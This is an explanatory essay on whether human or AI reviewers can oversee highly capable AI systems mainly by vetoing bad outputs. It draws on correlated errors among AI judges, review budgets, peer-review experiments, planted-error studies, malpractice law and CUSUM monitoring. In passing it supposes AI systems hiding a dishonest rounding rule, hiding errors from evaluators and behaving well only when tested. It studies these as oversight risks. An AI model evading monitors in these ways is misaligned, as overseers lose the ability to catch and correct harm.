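Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending rises. If all bad answers were equally likely to pass, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate in this test would cost an extra 3.8 times the price of an unchecked answer. The estimate rose to 9.9 times once they allowed for some bad answers passing more easily than others. The proof also requires that checkers approve some good output more often than any bad one, which nobody can guarantee when there are enormously many possible outputs. If checkers approve a bad answer most often, further checks make that answer more likely to be selected.

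AI judges do seem to share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. To express the loss, Kohli uses the formula

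effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Rankings suffer as well, since Kohli found about two effective votes when the judges chose between pairs of answers.

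Better judges may not solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the most accurate frontier models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, even when the models came from different companies. The most independent panel tested combined them with open-weight models.

Letting any judge on a panel veto an output could catch failures that a majority would approve, though it would also raise more false alarms. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. None of these tests involved a model trying to hide harm, so they are evidence that blind spots overlap, but they don't measure how many serious failures would get through.

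### The budget for each action

The expert time spent on each action limits how subtle a problem reviewers can detect. Buck Shlegeris makes this argument in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). He finds it implausible that early transformative models, which may not be much smarter than people, would take dangerous actions that an AI project could not understand even with its whole budget. But he thinks their actions could easily be too subtle for reviewers to catch with the budget available per action.

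Suppose the bank has 2,000 expert hours for its million outputs. That is about seven seconds for each, which is too little time to find a hidden rounding rule. If the reviewers instead spend ten minutes on each output in a random sample, they can read 12,000 and should expect to see about one of the 100 harmful outputs. If they check every alarm from the automatic detector, they need about 1,700 hours and see 95 of the harmful outputs.

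That leaves about 300 hours for ranking designs. At half an hour per comparison, the bank's experts can make roughly 600 comparisons, instead of the 4,000 the whole budget would have allowed. Certifying a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 by reading 30,000 samples would take 5,000 hours, which the bank doesn't have. Vetoes and rankings therefore compete for the experts' time, though less so when one review yields both judgements, because the reviewer reads the code only once. The two judgements still require some separate work, because tracing where the money goes doesn't show how traffic will grow over ten years.

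Developers can cut back on training labels more easily than on blocking. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, developers may do best to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each. This would help with rankings and with vetoes used as training data. But a veto that blocks actions has to cover every action that could do serious harm, however quickly the model learns.

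A veto also has to arrive in time. Shlegeris distinguishes an oversight process that produces too few judgements from one that produces them too late. If reviewers need a day to clear a suspicious transfer, either the software waits a day or the bank takes the risk of letting the transfer through unchecked. Late labels also make training less effective when the model learns from its own recent outputs, but the bank can still use a ranking that arrives a day late. A veto that arrives a day late may come after the money has been sent.

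## How well people rank strong outputs and how well they find errors

The case for relying on a veto depends on people being able to recognise a serious error more easily than they can choose between two good outputs. Researchers have tested both kinds of judgement by giving the same work to several experts, but most of these tests measure how often the experts agree rather than how often they are right. If two reviewers at the bank both overlook the hidden rounding rule, for example, they agree but are both wrong.

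### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of outputs on which two raters reach the same verdict, can be misleadingly high when both are looking for something rare. Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 outputs and each flags 20 as unacceptable, but only 10 of the outputs are flagged by both. They agree on those 10 and on the 970 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 98 per cent, even though each rater passed half of the outputs that the other flagged.

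Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both reviewers flagged outputs at random, at the same rates as before. They would both flag an output with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and both pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98, so p_e is the sum, 0.9608. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

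Kappa doesn't measure how many failures get through. The two reviewers flagged 30 different outputs between them. If those 30 are the only unacceptable ones, each reviewer missed a third of them. If only the 10 on both lists are unacceptable, neither reviewer missed anything, and half of each reviewer's flags were false alarms. If all 30 are unacceptable and both reviewers missed another 100, each missed 110 of 130. Kappa is 0.49 in all three cases. Counting misses requires an independent way to know which outputs are unacceptable.

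### Ranking professional work

Experts often disagree about which of two pieces of professional work is better. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), collected work tasks from 44 occupations, such as making a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation read the original request and compared a professional's work with an AI model's, without being told which was which. They could prefer either or call it a tie. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 70.8 per cent of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other had a preference.

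The gap between this figure and the 98 per cent agreement of the bank's two reviewers is mostly due to different rates of chance agreement. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, random choices would agree 50 per cent of the time, and 70.8 per cent agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42, not much below the reviewers' 0.49.

Agreement can also be used to estimate accuracy if one of the two pieces really is better and the experts err independently. Two experts who are each right with probability a then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so an agreement rate of 0.708 implies that a is about 0.82. But experts who share a bias agree more often without being right more often. The graders particularly liked Claude Opus 4.1 for its formatting and layout, and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly. If many of them gave layout too much weight, this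 estimate would overstate their accuracy.

Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, because chance plays a larger part when two outputs are close in quality. However, part of the pattern would appear even if the experts' skill never changed. GPT-4o won 12.5 per cent of its comparisons and GPT-5 won 39 per cent. Leaving ties aside, graders who picked winners at random at those rates would agree 78 per cent of the time about GPT-4o and 52 per cent of the time about GPT-5. Raw agreement can therefore fall as models approach human level simply because the human's work wins less often.

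Careful ranking is also slow. An expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work for the first time, compared with 404 minutes to do the task. If the bank's experts worked at that pace, they could make about 165 comparisons in their 300 spare hours instead of 600. OpenAI's automated grader was much cheaper and agreed with human experts 65.7 per cent of the time. It did worse on work from OpenAI's stronger models. Since the grader was based on GPT-5, it may have favoured work that resembled its own.

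Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was in the cases where it had lost to the professional. The experts called about 3 per cent of this work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. They considered roughly another quarter unfit for use but not dangerous. In 23 per cent of cases they thought the model's work was better than the professional's, and they rated most of the rest as usable but weaker. A veto on egregious failures would have let nearly all of this work through, so the rankings recorded differences that such a veto is designed to ignore. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report how often two experts agreed that a piece of work was catastrophic, the figure that a developer relying on a veto would most need.

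Experts can also avoid direct ranking by writing down beforehand what a good answer should contain. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, does this with rubrics written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the benchmark. The best models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their performance dropped by a third in the worst case, and they remained unreliable in emergencies. So average scores can rise while models still fail in ways that a physician would want to block. Rubrics make it easier to check for those failures separately, but graders who follow a rubric will miss any danger that the physicians forgot to include.

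### Two committees for the same paper

Scientific peer reviewers must both find errors and choose the best work. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how consistently its reviewers do this. In 2021 the conference's chairs picked 10 per cent of submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees, without telling the committees about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analyses the 882 submissions that remained when the first reviews came out. The table shows kappa calculated from the paper's counts.

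| Decision | Papers chosen by each committee | Chosen by both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 206 and 195 | 99 | 77.0% | 0.34 |
| Select for a talk or spotlight | 29 and 25 | 3 | 94.6% | 0.08 |
| Flag for ethics review | 23 and 22 | 3 | 95.6% | 0.11 |

The committees agreed somewhat on which papers to accept but hardly at all on which to highlight, partly because talks and spotlights also depended on criteria such as interest to a broad audience. Ordinary acceptance decisions would also have been more arbitrary if the conference had been more selective. Rejecting the accepted papers that committees considered borderline would have lowered kappa, the measure of agreement between committees, to about 0.25. Accepting the borderline rejections would have left it almost unchanged.

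Even people who know the work well find it hard to rank. In a parallel survey at the same conference, researchers who had written several papers together disagreed about a third of the time over which was better.

The ethics flags fit less well with the idea that people easily agree on problems. Raw agreement was over 95 per cent, but only three papers were on both lists. A flag only requested specialist review, and Beygelzimer and colleagues explain that reviewers were unsure which papers to flag. The result is therefore weak evidence about agreement on obviously harmful work, but it is good evidence that asking a yes-or-no question is not enough to produce agreement and that a veto needs a clear definition of what to block.

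In one widely quoted comparison, two committees reviewed the same papers. The second would have rejected 50.6 per cent of the papers that the first accepted, and accepted 14.9 per cent of those that the first rejected. Random decisions would have given about 77 and 23 per cent, so the committees reduced both figures by roughly a third. The two figures differ because most papers are rejected, not because reviewers are better at spotting bad papers than good ones.

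The conference judged the quality of the duplicated papers almost separately from whether they had a disqualifying flaw. It accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. The chairs rejected four papers for such flaws after one committee had recommended them, including one it had chosen for a spotlight. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers. Six cases are very few, but they suggest that reviewers can rate a paper very highly while missing a disqualifying flaw, and that finding such a flaw may be harder than agreeing about it afterwards.

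However, when the chairs later showed committee members the other committee's reviews for papers on which the two had disagreed, members said in only 7 per cent of responses that the other committee had been right. They called the paper borderline in 48 per cent and stood by the original decision in 45 per cent. Some of the disagreements concerned incorrect proofs or faulty methods that only one committee had found. On 24 papers, the committees were each unanimous but reached opposite verdicts, so a developer who consulted only one such panel would have mistaken its unanimity for certainty.

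### Weak papers and strong papers

The 2014 experiment had much the same result, with two committees disagreeing on 43 of 166 papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the conference that year, and they later examined why. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, treat each score as a sum of three parts:

y = f + b + ε.

Each reviewer's score has three parts: f, the quality that all reviewers perceive; b, the reviewer's general generosity or severity; and ε, the reviewer's personal opinion of the particular paper. With b removed, f and ε contributed almost equally to the variation in scores, so about half of that variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

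They then checked the scores' accuracy against how often other researchers cited each paper over the following seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores correlated with a measure of citations at 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

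This is probably the most direct support for the premise that people judge the bottom of the range better than the top, but it is modest. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Accepted papers also have a narrow range of high scores, which tends to weaken a correlation even if reviewers judge those papers just as well. A paper that few people cite is not an egregious failure, and citations are a doubtful measure of quality. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than their scores did, perhaps because clearly written papers reassure reviewers and attract readers.

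Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that accepted papers based on the length of their reference lists would agree with each other and both be wrong. If a process will make errors, some variation may even be useful, because it prevents the same kind of good paper from being rejected every time.

More recent estimates for peer review are similar, although they come from a model rather than a new experiment. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used nearly 135,000 public reviews from ICLR, another machine learning conference, to simulate what a second committee would have decided. The estimated disagreement was 20 to 25 per cent for 2017 to 2025, with no reliable trend. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it gave 21.9 per cent disagreement among papers that reached a decision, below the 26.6 per cent the experiment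 had found. One likely reason is that reviewers see each other's comments before they settle on a final score. The model attributes the resulting agreement to the paper's quality, but some of it may come from reviewers influencing one another.

### Errors planted on purpose

Experimenters can count the errors reviewers miss by planting the errors themselves. The results suggest that experts don't find errors easily. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a medical paper and sent it to experienced reviewers. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a review of research on the subject, none of them found more than five. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two errors.

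Schroter and colleagues ran a larger test in 2008 with reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, and the average reviewer found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, assigning patients to treatments in a way that can skew the result. More than 60 per cent of them found it, according to a passage from the study quoted by the economist Chris Blattman. In the first paper, reviewers therefore caught the other eight major errors less than 25 per cent of the time on average.

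Training helped peer reviewers find only slightly more errors. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers, and rates the evidence as low-certainty. The benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

Reviewers miss naturally occurring problems as well as planted errors, which might be unusually artificial or well hidden. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real clinical trials.

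However, a reviewer needs to find only one serious error to reject a paper, and is more likely to find one in a paper that has nine. In the BMJ study, 76 per cent of even the untrained reviewers recommended rejection. Suppose that a reviewer has a 29 per cent chance of catching each major error, independently of the others. The reviewer would miss all nine errors only about 5 per cent of the time, but if the paper had just one error, the reviewer would miss it 71 per cent of the time. Three reviewers working independently would all miss that one error about 36 per cent of the time, and more often if they tended to miss the same errors.

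A veto should therefore work much better on output that is bad in many ways than on output with one hidden defect. The bank's reviewers would have many reasons to stop code full of crashes, wrong totals and missing records, but only one reason to stop code that is excellent except for a dishonest rounding rule. A highly capable system seems more likely to fail in the second way, because it makes fewer of the ordinary mistakes that would warn the reviewers.

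An AI developer might find errors better than a medical journal does, because it can pay people to search for a short list of specific failures, while journal reviewers must assess a whole study. Many errors of method are also far less serious than failures such as theft. But the experimenters were not trying to win the reviewers' approval, and a model trained to convince its evaluators might learn to hide its errors better than they did.

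### Pointing out an error

As in debate, a critic can help people look for errors. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that writes comments on another model's answer and attaches each comment to the passage it concerns. To test such critics, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and ranked several critiques of the altered code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) explains why a single overall ranking was not enough. One critique might identify a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another mentions two trivial faults and makes no mistakes. OpenAI therefore asked separately whether a critique was comprehensive and whether it included invented bugs or nitpicking.

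For a veto, the critique that finds the serious bug is clearly more valuable, as long as somebody can discard the false claim. That takes expert time, and a critic that reports nonexistent bugs can recreate the problem of the 10,000 false alarms. Unlike reviewers of a superhuman system, the contractors had inserted the bug themselves, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. People could also understand the bugs, because people had written them.

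The test also shows that a veto doesn't remove all need for ranking, because someone who trains critics has to decide which of two critiques is better. This may be much easier than ranking two payment systems, particularly when the bug is known.

A different method can expose an error even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for answers that cannot all be correct. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations to equivalent boards, and GPT-4 forecast that sports records would move up and down over time. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

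The reasoning is simple. Suppose two positions must have the same true value v, but a model assigns them the values a and b. Then

|a − v| + |b − v| ≥ |a − b|,

so at least one of the answers is wrong by half the gap or more. If a chess engine gives White a 70 per cent chance of winning on one board and a 40 per cent chance on its equivalent, one estimate must be off by at least 15 percentage points. The evaluator doesn't need to know which estimate it is, or to play chess as well as the engine.

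The bank could test its payment software the same way. If transfers are free, sending $100 once must leave the same balances as sending $10 ten times. If a hidden rule takes a fixed fraction of a cent from each transfer, ten transfers will lose ten times as much as one, and the reviewers will discover the theft without understanding the code. But if the rule takes a fixed percentage, both routes lose the same amount and the software passes. It would also pass if the rule operated only under a rare coincidence of timing that the test did not reproduce. Passing a consistency check therefore doesn't prove the software correct, for the same reason that two committees counting references can agree and still be wrong.

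A failed check doesn't always justify a veto, either. Fluri and colleagues found inconsistencies even in systems that may perform better than people, and a chess engine that occasionally misjudges a position can still beat every human opponent. The bank would have good reason to block software that loses money when a customer splits a payment, but it might well accept software whose traffic forecasts change slightly when someone lists the branches in a different order.

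## How malpractice standards oversee human experts

Judges regularly decide whether a surgeon or a company director has done an unacceptable job, although few judges could do either job themselves. In medicine and company law, courts usually exercise something like a veto. They ask whether the expert's conduct fell below a minimum standard, without deciding which of several acceptable courses was best.

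### What English courts decide about doctors

In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient sued after suffering fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had neither given him a muscle relaxant nor restrained him, and medical opinion was divided on both precautions. The jury found for the hospital. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) restates the test the judge gave the jury. Doctors are not negligent in diagnosis or treatment if they followed a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical opinion". That body can be small, and in *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995) the Court of Appeal accepted a body of about 11 spinal specialists among more than 1,000 surgeons.

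A judge cannot hold a doctor negligent just for siding with the group of experts the judge finds less convincing. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1984). Two consultants thought a patient probably had tuberculosis, but they operated to check for cancer before the tuberculosis test results arrived. The operation damaged a nerve to her vocal cords, and she turned out to have tuberculosis. The trial judge preferred the experts who said the consultants should have waited, but the Lords held that his preference did not establish negligence.

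*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added a limit. The Lords held that a court may reject a body of professional opinion if the judge is not satisfied that it is "reasonable or responsible" (judgment quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion that withstands logical analysis. In this case, a two-year-old boy in hospital had two episodes of serious breathing trouble, and the doctor responsible did not come. He then suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. The doctor said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and experts disagreed about whether that would have been proper. The Lords did not reject expert opinion in this case, and they expected courts to do so only rarely.

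Under Bolitho, an outsider can test an expert's reasoning without knowing the right answer, much as with a consistency check. But two opposing opinions can both pass this test. In McCulloch, a 39-year-old man died the day after a hospital discharged him. A cardiologist had not offered him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. One expert would usually have prescribed the drug to reduce the fluid around the heart. Another saw no clear benefit without pain and pointed to the patient's history of stomach trouble. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable, and the family lost at trial and in both appeals.

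Patients make the final choice among acceptable treatments. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors have had to tell patients about reasonable alternatives and any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. The UK Supreme Court's press summary on *McCulloch* gives the example of a doctor who identifies ten possible treatments and rules out six with the support of a responsible body of opinion. The doctor must then explain the remaining four. *McCulloch* was a Scottish case, but Ruck Keene (2023), in *Bolam, Bolitho and Informed Consent*, notes that the same rule applies in England.

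Professional opinion therefore determines which treatments are excluded, and the patient ranks the rest, partly on grounds that medical skill cannot settle, such as how much pain to accept for a longer life. The bank could similarly have engineers exclude unsound designs for the payment software, then choose among the rest according to its own plans.

### American juries and company directors

American courts traditionally judged doctors by the customary practice of their profession. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) quotes the older test, which refers to methods "generally recognized and accepted by the branch of the profession" to which the doctor belongs. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential statements of the law, approved a new standard as part of the *Restatement of the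 Law Third*. It requires "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, according to epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025).

Under this standard, customary practice informs the verdict but does not determine it, as UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains, so a jury may find that a whole profession's custom falls short. The Restatement binds no court until a state adopts it. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. Under either standard, the jury decides whether the care was competent, without having to identify the best care available.

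Letting outsiders overrule a profession also has risks. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held two ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a young patient for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The court reasoned that the test was cheap and harmless. However, only about 1 in 25,000 people in that age group had the disease. If the test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of healthy people, it would produce about 250 false alarms for every real case. The profession may therefore have had better reasons for its custom than the judges recognized.

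Company directors receive even more latitude than doctors. Under the business judgment rule, which Delaware courts have developed in most detail, a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that their decision served the company. A shareholder can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the directors had a personal interest in the deal or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. Otherwise, as long as the decision had some rational business purpose, the court does not ask whether it was wise, even if it led to large losses.

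In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against directors who had agreed to sell their company for well above its market price. They had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without reading the agreement. The court faulted them for not finding out what the company was worth, but did not claim to know its value itself. When a shareholder rebuts the business judgment presumption, the directors generally have to prove that the deal was fair, and the court examines its substance. Judges can avoid ruling on the merits of a decision only while they have reason to trust the directors' motives and process.

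These rules show that a layperson can exercise a veto with help from experts. They give less support to the idea that nobody involved needs to be able to judge quality. The witnesses who tell a court what is acceptable are usually doctors who could also say which treatment they prefer, as they did in McCulloch. Malpractice law is also not the main reason medicine improves. Much of the improvement comes from clinical trials and specialist training, which both depend on finding out which treatments are better.

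### How well doctors recognise poor care

A court that relies on expert advice can enforce a minimum standard only as reliably as the experts can recognise a breach. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested this ability in a study published in 2001, in which 14 trained internists reviewed the records of 111 patients who had died in US veterans' hospitals. The reliability of their ratings was 0.34 for two reviewers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If one reviewer thought that better care would probably or definitely have prevented a death, the next reviewer had a 16 per cent chance of agreeing and an 18 per cent chance of calling the death definitely not preventable.

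The disagreement also affected the study's conclusions. Reviewers rated about 23 per cent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, and 6 per cent as probably or definitely preventable. After allowing for the patients' prospects and the uneven spread of the ratings, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5 per cent of the patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with optimal care. This estimate was lower partly because many of the patients were so ill that better care could not have given them much longer. Counting individual verdicts also exaggerated the number of clear failures, because a death that one reviewer considered clearly preventable often looked unavoidable to others.

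Russell Localio and colleagues had found similar disagreement in 1996, using 7,533 New York hospital records that two physicians had independently reviewed for adverse events, meaning injuries caused by treatment rather than by the illness. Both reviewers clearly found one in 10 per cent of cases, and they flatly contradicted each other in 12.9 per cent. An adverse event is not necessarily negligence, and neither study tested whether doctors would recognise a blatant error such as operating on the wrong leg. But many malpractice disputes concern uncertain cases like these, and a second opinion is a weak safeguard when it so often contradicts the first.

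Reviewers also judge care more harshly when they know it ended badly. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney gave anaesthetists descriptions of the same treatment with different outcomes. When the injury was permanent instead of temporary, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. The bank's reviewers could make the same mistake with software, condemning a reasonable decision because it lost money or approving a reckless one because nothing went wrong.

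### Patterns that single cases hide

Case-by-case review can fail even when each verdict is defensible. In 2001, a public inquiry into children's heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary, in England, found that 30 to 35 more children under the age of one had died after open-heart surgery there between 1991 and 1995 than at a typical English unit. The children were seriously ill, so each death had a plausible explanation, and the surgeons could attribute a bad year to small numbers or unusually difficult cases. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, had raised concerns for years. The hospital had plenty of data, but nobody was clearly responsible for acting on it. *An initial synthesis of statistical sources concerning the nature and outcomes* (Spiegelhalter, 1999), prepared for the inquiry, compared Bristol's heart surgery unit with other specialist centres.

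Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP) near Manchester, exploited the same weakness. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, put his confirmed murders at 215, with another 45 probable. Many of the victims were elderly, and he certified many of the deaths himself. In March 1998 another local doctor told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. A medical adviser to the health authority then read some of the patients' records for the police and saw no sign of murder. Shipman killed three more people before his arrest. He had written the records himself and falsified some to invent a history of illness, so a reviewer had little reason to question any single death.

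Adding up patient outcomes over several years can reveal harm that does not appear in the records. Shipman had about 3,600 patients, and at the national death rate of 1.1 per cent a year, about 40 of them would normally die each year. In a single year, 18 extra deaths would not stand out from random variation at the usual 99 per cent threshold. Over ten years, the same excess each year would add up to 180 deaths above an expected total of 396. Random variation in that total would typically be about √396, or 20 deaths, so the excess would be nine times as large.

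Nobody wants to wait ten years for the answer. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a method that updates the evidence as outcomes arrive. It compares two hypotheses, that the patients' odds of dying are normal and that they are R times as high. Suppose a patient's expected chance of dying is p. The patient's outcome then adds one of two scores to a running total:

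log(R / (1 − p + Rp)) if the patient dies,

log(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) if the patient survives.

*Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives these scores for a closely related chart, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. Its total never falls below zero, so a surgeon's earlier successes cannot hide a later decline.

Suppose the test is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, so R is 2. If a patient had a 10 per cent chance of dying, a death adds 0.60 to the total and survival subtracts 0.10. If the chance was 50 per cent, a death adds only 0.29, so surgeons are not penalised for accepting sicker patients. The alarm sounds when the total crosses a threshold, which is about log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, if the chance of each kind of error is 1 per cent. If a surgeon's odds really have doubled and their patients would normally have a 10 per cent risk, the total rises by about 0.03 per operation.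 It therefore takes roughly 150 operations to reach the threshold. By then about 27 patients have died instead of the expected 15, so about 12 have died unnecessarily, though none of the 27 deaths has to look like negligence.

Applied to the historical data, the method could have raised an alarm about Bristol once a national register of heart surgery for 1991 was published. For Shipman, the alarm would have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom the researchers compared him with. Spiegelhalter and Best acknowledge that detection in 1985 was possible only in theory, because nobody had data on GPs' death rates.

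Cumulative monitoring also raises false alarms. In a pilot study of 1,009 GPs, 12 crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. Even after adjustment for age, death rates varied more than 30-fold between GPs. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend the method as a screening tool for deciding where to investigate. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reports that regulators have similarly replaced some routine inspection with checks targeted at the greatest risks.

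The method works better for hospitals that record each patient's risk carefully. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system using risk adjusted sequential probability ratio testing* applied it to 23,020 heart operations in Massachusetts. Over 83 hospital-years, the method raised six alarms, compared with five in the state's own reports. Monitoring GPs' practices is harder, partly because a murderer who knew about the monitoring could move before the evidence built up. Simulations therefore covered only three years, and in them CUSUM charts reliably detected a killer only at about ten murders a year. On real Scottish data, the same charts would have flagged between 15 and 28 per cent of practices.

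### What a superhuman system lacks

Malpractice law assumes that an expert has peers of roughly equal skill, and a superhuman system has no human peers. Other AI systems might serve as peers and judge whether its work was acceptable. But the Bolam test requires only one responsible body of opinion, however small, to accept the work. If several models miss the same errors, they can form such a body and approve output that should be blocked. The overlapping errors of Kohli's nine AI judges suggest that this is a real danger. A developer would be safer reversing the rule, so that one well-founded objection from any AI peer is enough to block an output.

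The developer could also look for different kinds of evidence. Other doctors suspected Shipman, but so did a local undertaker, who noticed how many of his patients were dying. The police caught him after a victim's daughter, a solicitor, challenged a forged will. The undertaker and the daughter did not need to be better doctors than Shipman, because they were not relying on his medical notes. For the bank, the equivalent might be customers' own records of their balances. A Bolitho-style challenge could also help if AI peers can explain a flaw in terms a person can follow.

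The law also relies on the selection and training of doctors, who pass examinations and work under supervision for years before they see patients alone. Developers can test an AI system more intensively in some ways, for example by giving it the same case thousands of times. But a human doctor who passes an examination has little reason to practise differently afterwards, while a model might behave well only when it detects a test. A mistake in selecting a model would also affect far more patients, because a flawed model could be doing every GP's job at once, whereas Shipman was one of about 27,000 GPs in England and Wales.

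Copying a model would also weaken cumulative monitoring. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons*, a *Lancet* paper that applies control charts to Bristol and Shipman, distinguishes common-cause variation, which comes from a system's normal operation, from special-cause variation, which has a particular explanation. Shipman's death rate stood out because most other GPs did not have the same excess deaths. If every copy of a model caused the same excess harm, and the developer compared the copies only with one another, the harm would look like common-cause variation. The developer would need an outside baseline, such as results from before the model was introduced or from an independently built system.

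Human experts usually share motives with the people who judge them. Most doctors don't want their patients to die, and even selfish ones fear disgrace and prison. Courts know what tempts a director, so they can look for a personal stake in a deal. Nobody has a comparable list of what might tempt a superhuman system, and AI peers cannot supply one unless their own motives are trustworthy. In company law, doubts about a director's motives give courts a reason to examine the decision itself. Applying this approach to AI would require evaluators to judge the substance of its work, which a veto was supposed to make unnecessary.

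Finally, malpractice law mostly acts after the harm, by awarding money. An AI system has no money, but the law could make its developer pay, much as the family in McCulloch sued the health board and not the cardiologist. This would work reasonably well for the stolen fractions of a cent, which the bank could refund with interest, but poorly for harm that costs more than the developer owns, because a larger award does little more to deter a company already facing bankruptcy.

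## Whether coarse or noisy feedback is enough to bring out a model's abilities

If evaluators can only veto outputs, something else has to make those outputs excellent. Defenders of the proposal usually point to pretraining. A model trained on millions of programs may already be able to write sound payment software, and may write mediocre code only because most of its training code is mediocre. Feedback would then only have to bring out that ability, and a few examples, a set of tests or many unreliable labels might be enough.

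Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to use abilities it already has. Teaching a new skill takes more information, because the feedback has to convey the skill itself. A success-or-failure reward carries a single bit, which may be plenty for choosing between two styles of code the model can already write but is very little for teaching bookkeeping to a model with no prior exposure to it.

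### Abilities locked behind a password

Elicitation is hard to study because nobody knows in advance what a model could do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding abilities. In their terms, a model "exhibits" an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because that would supply the ability.

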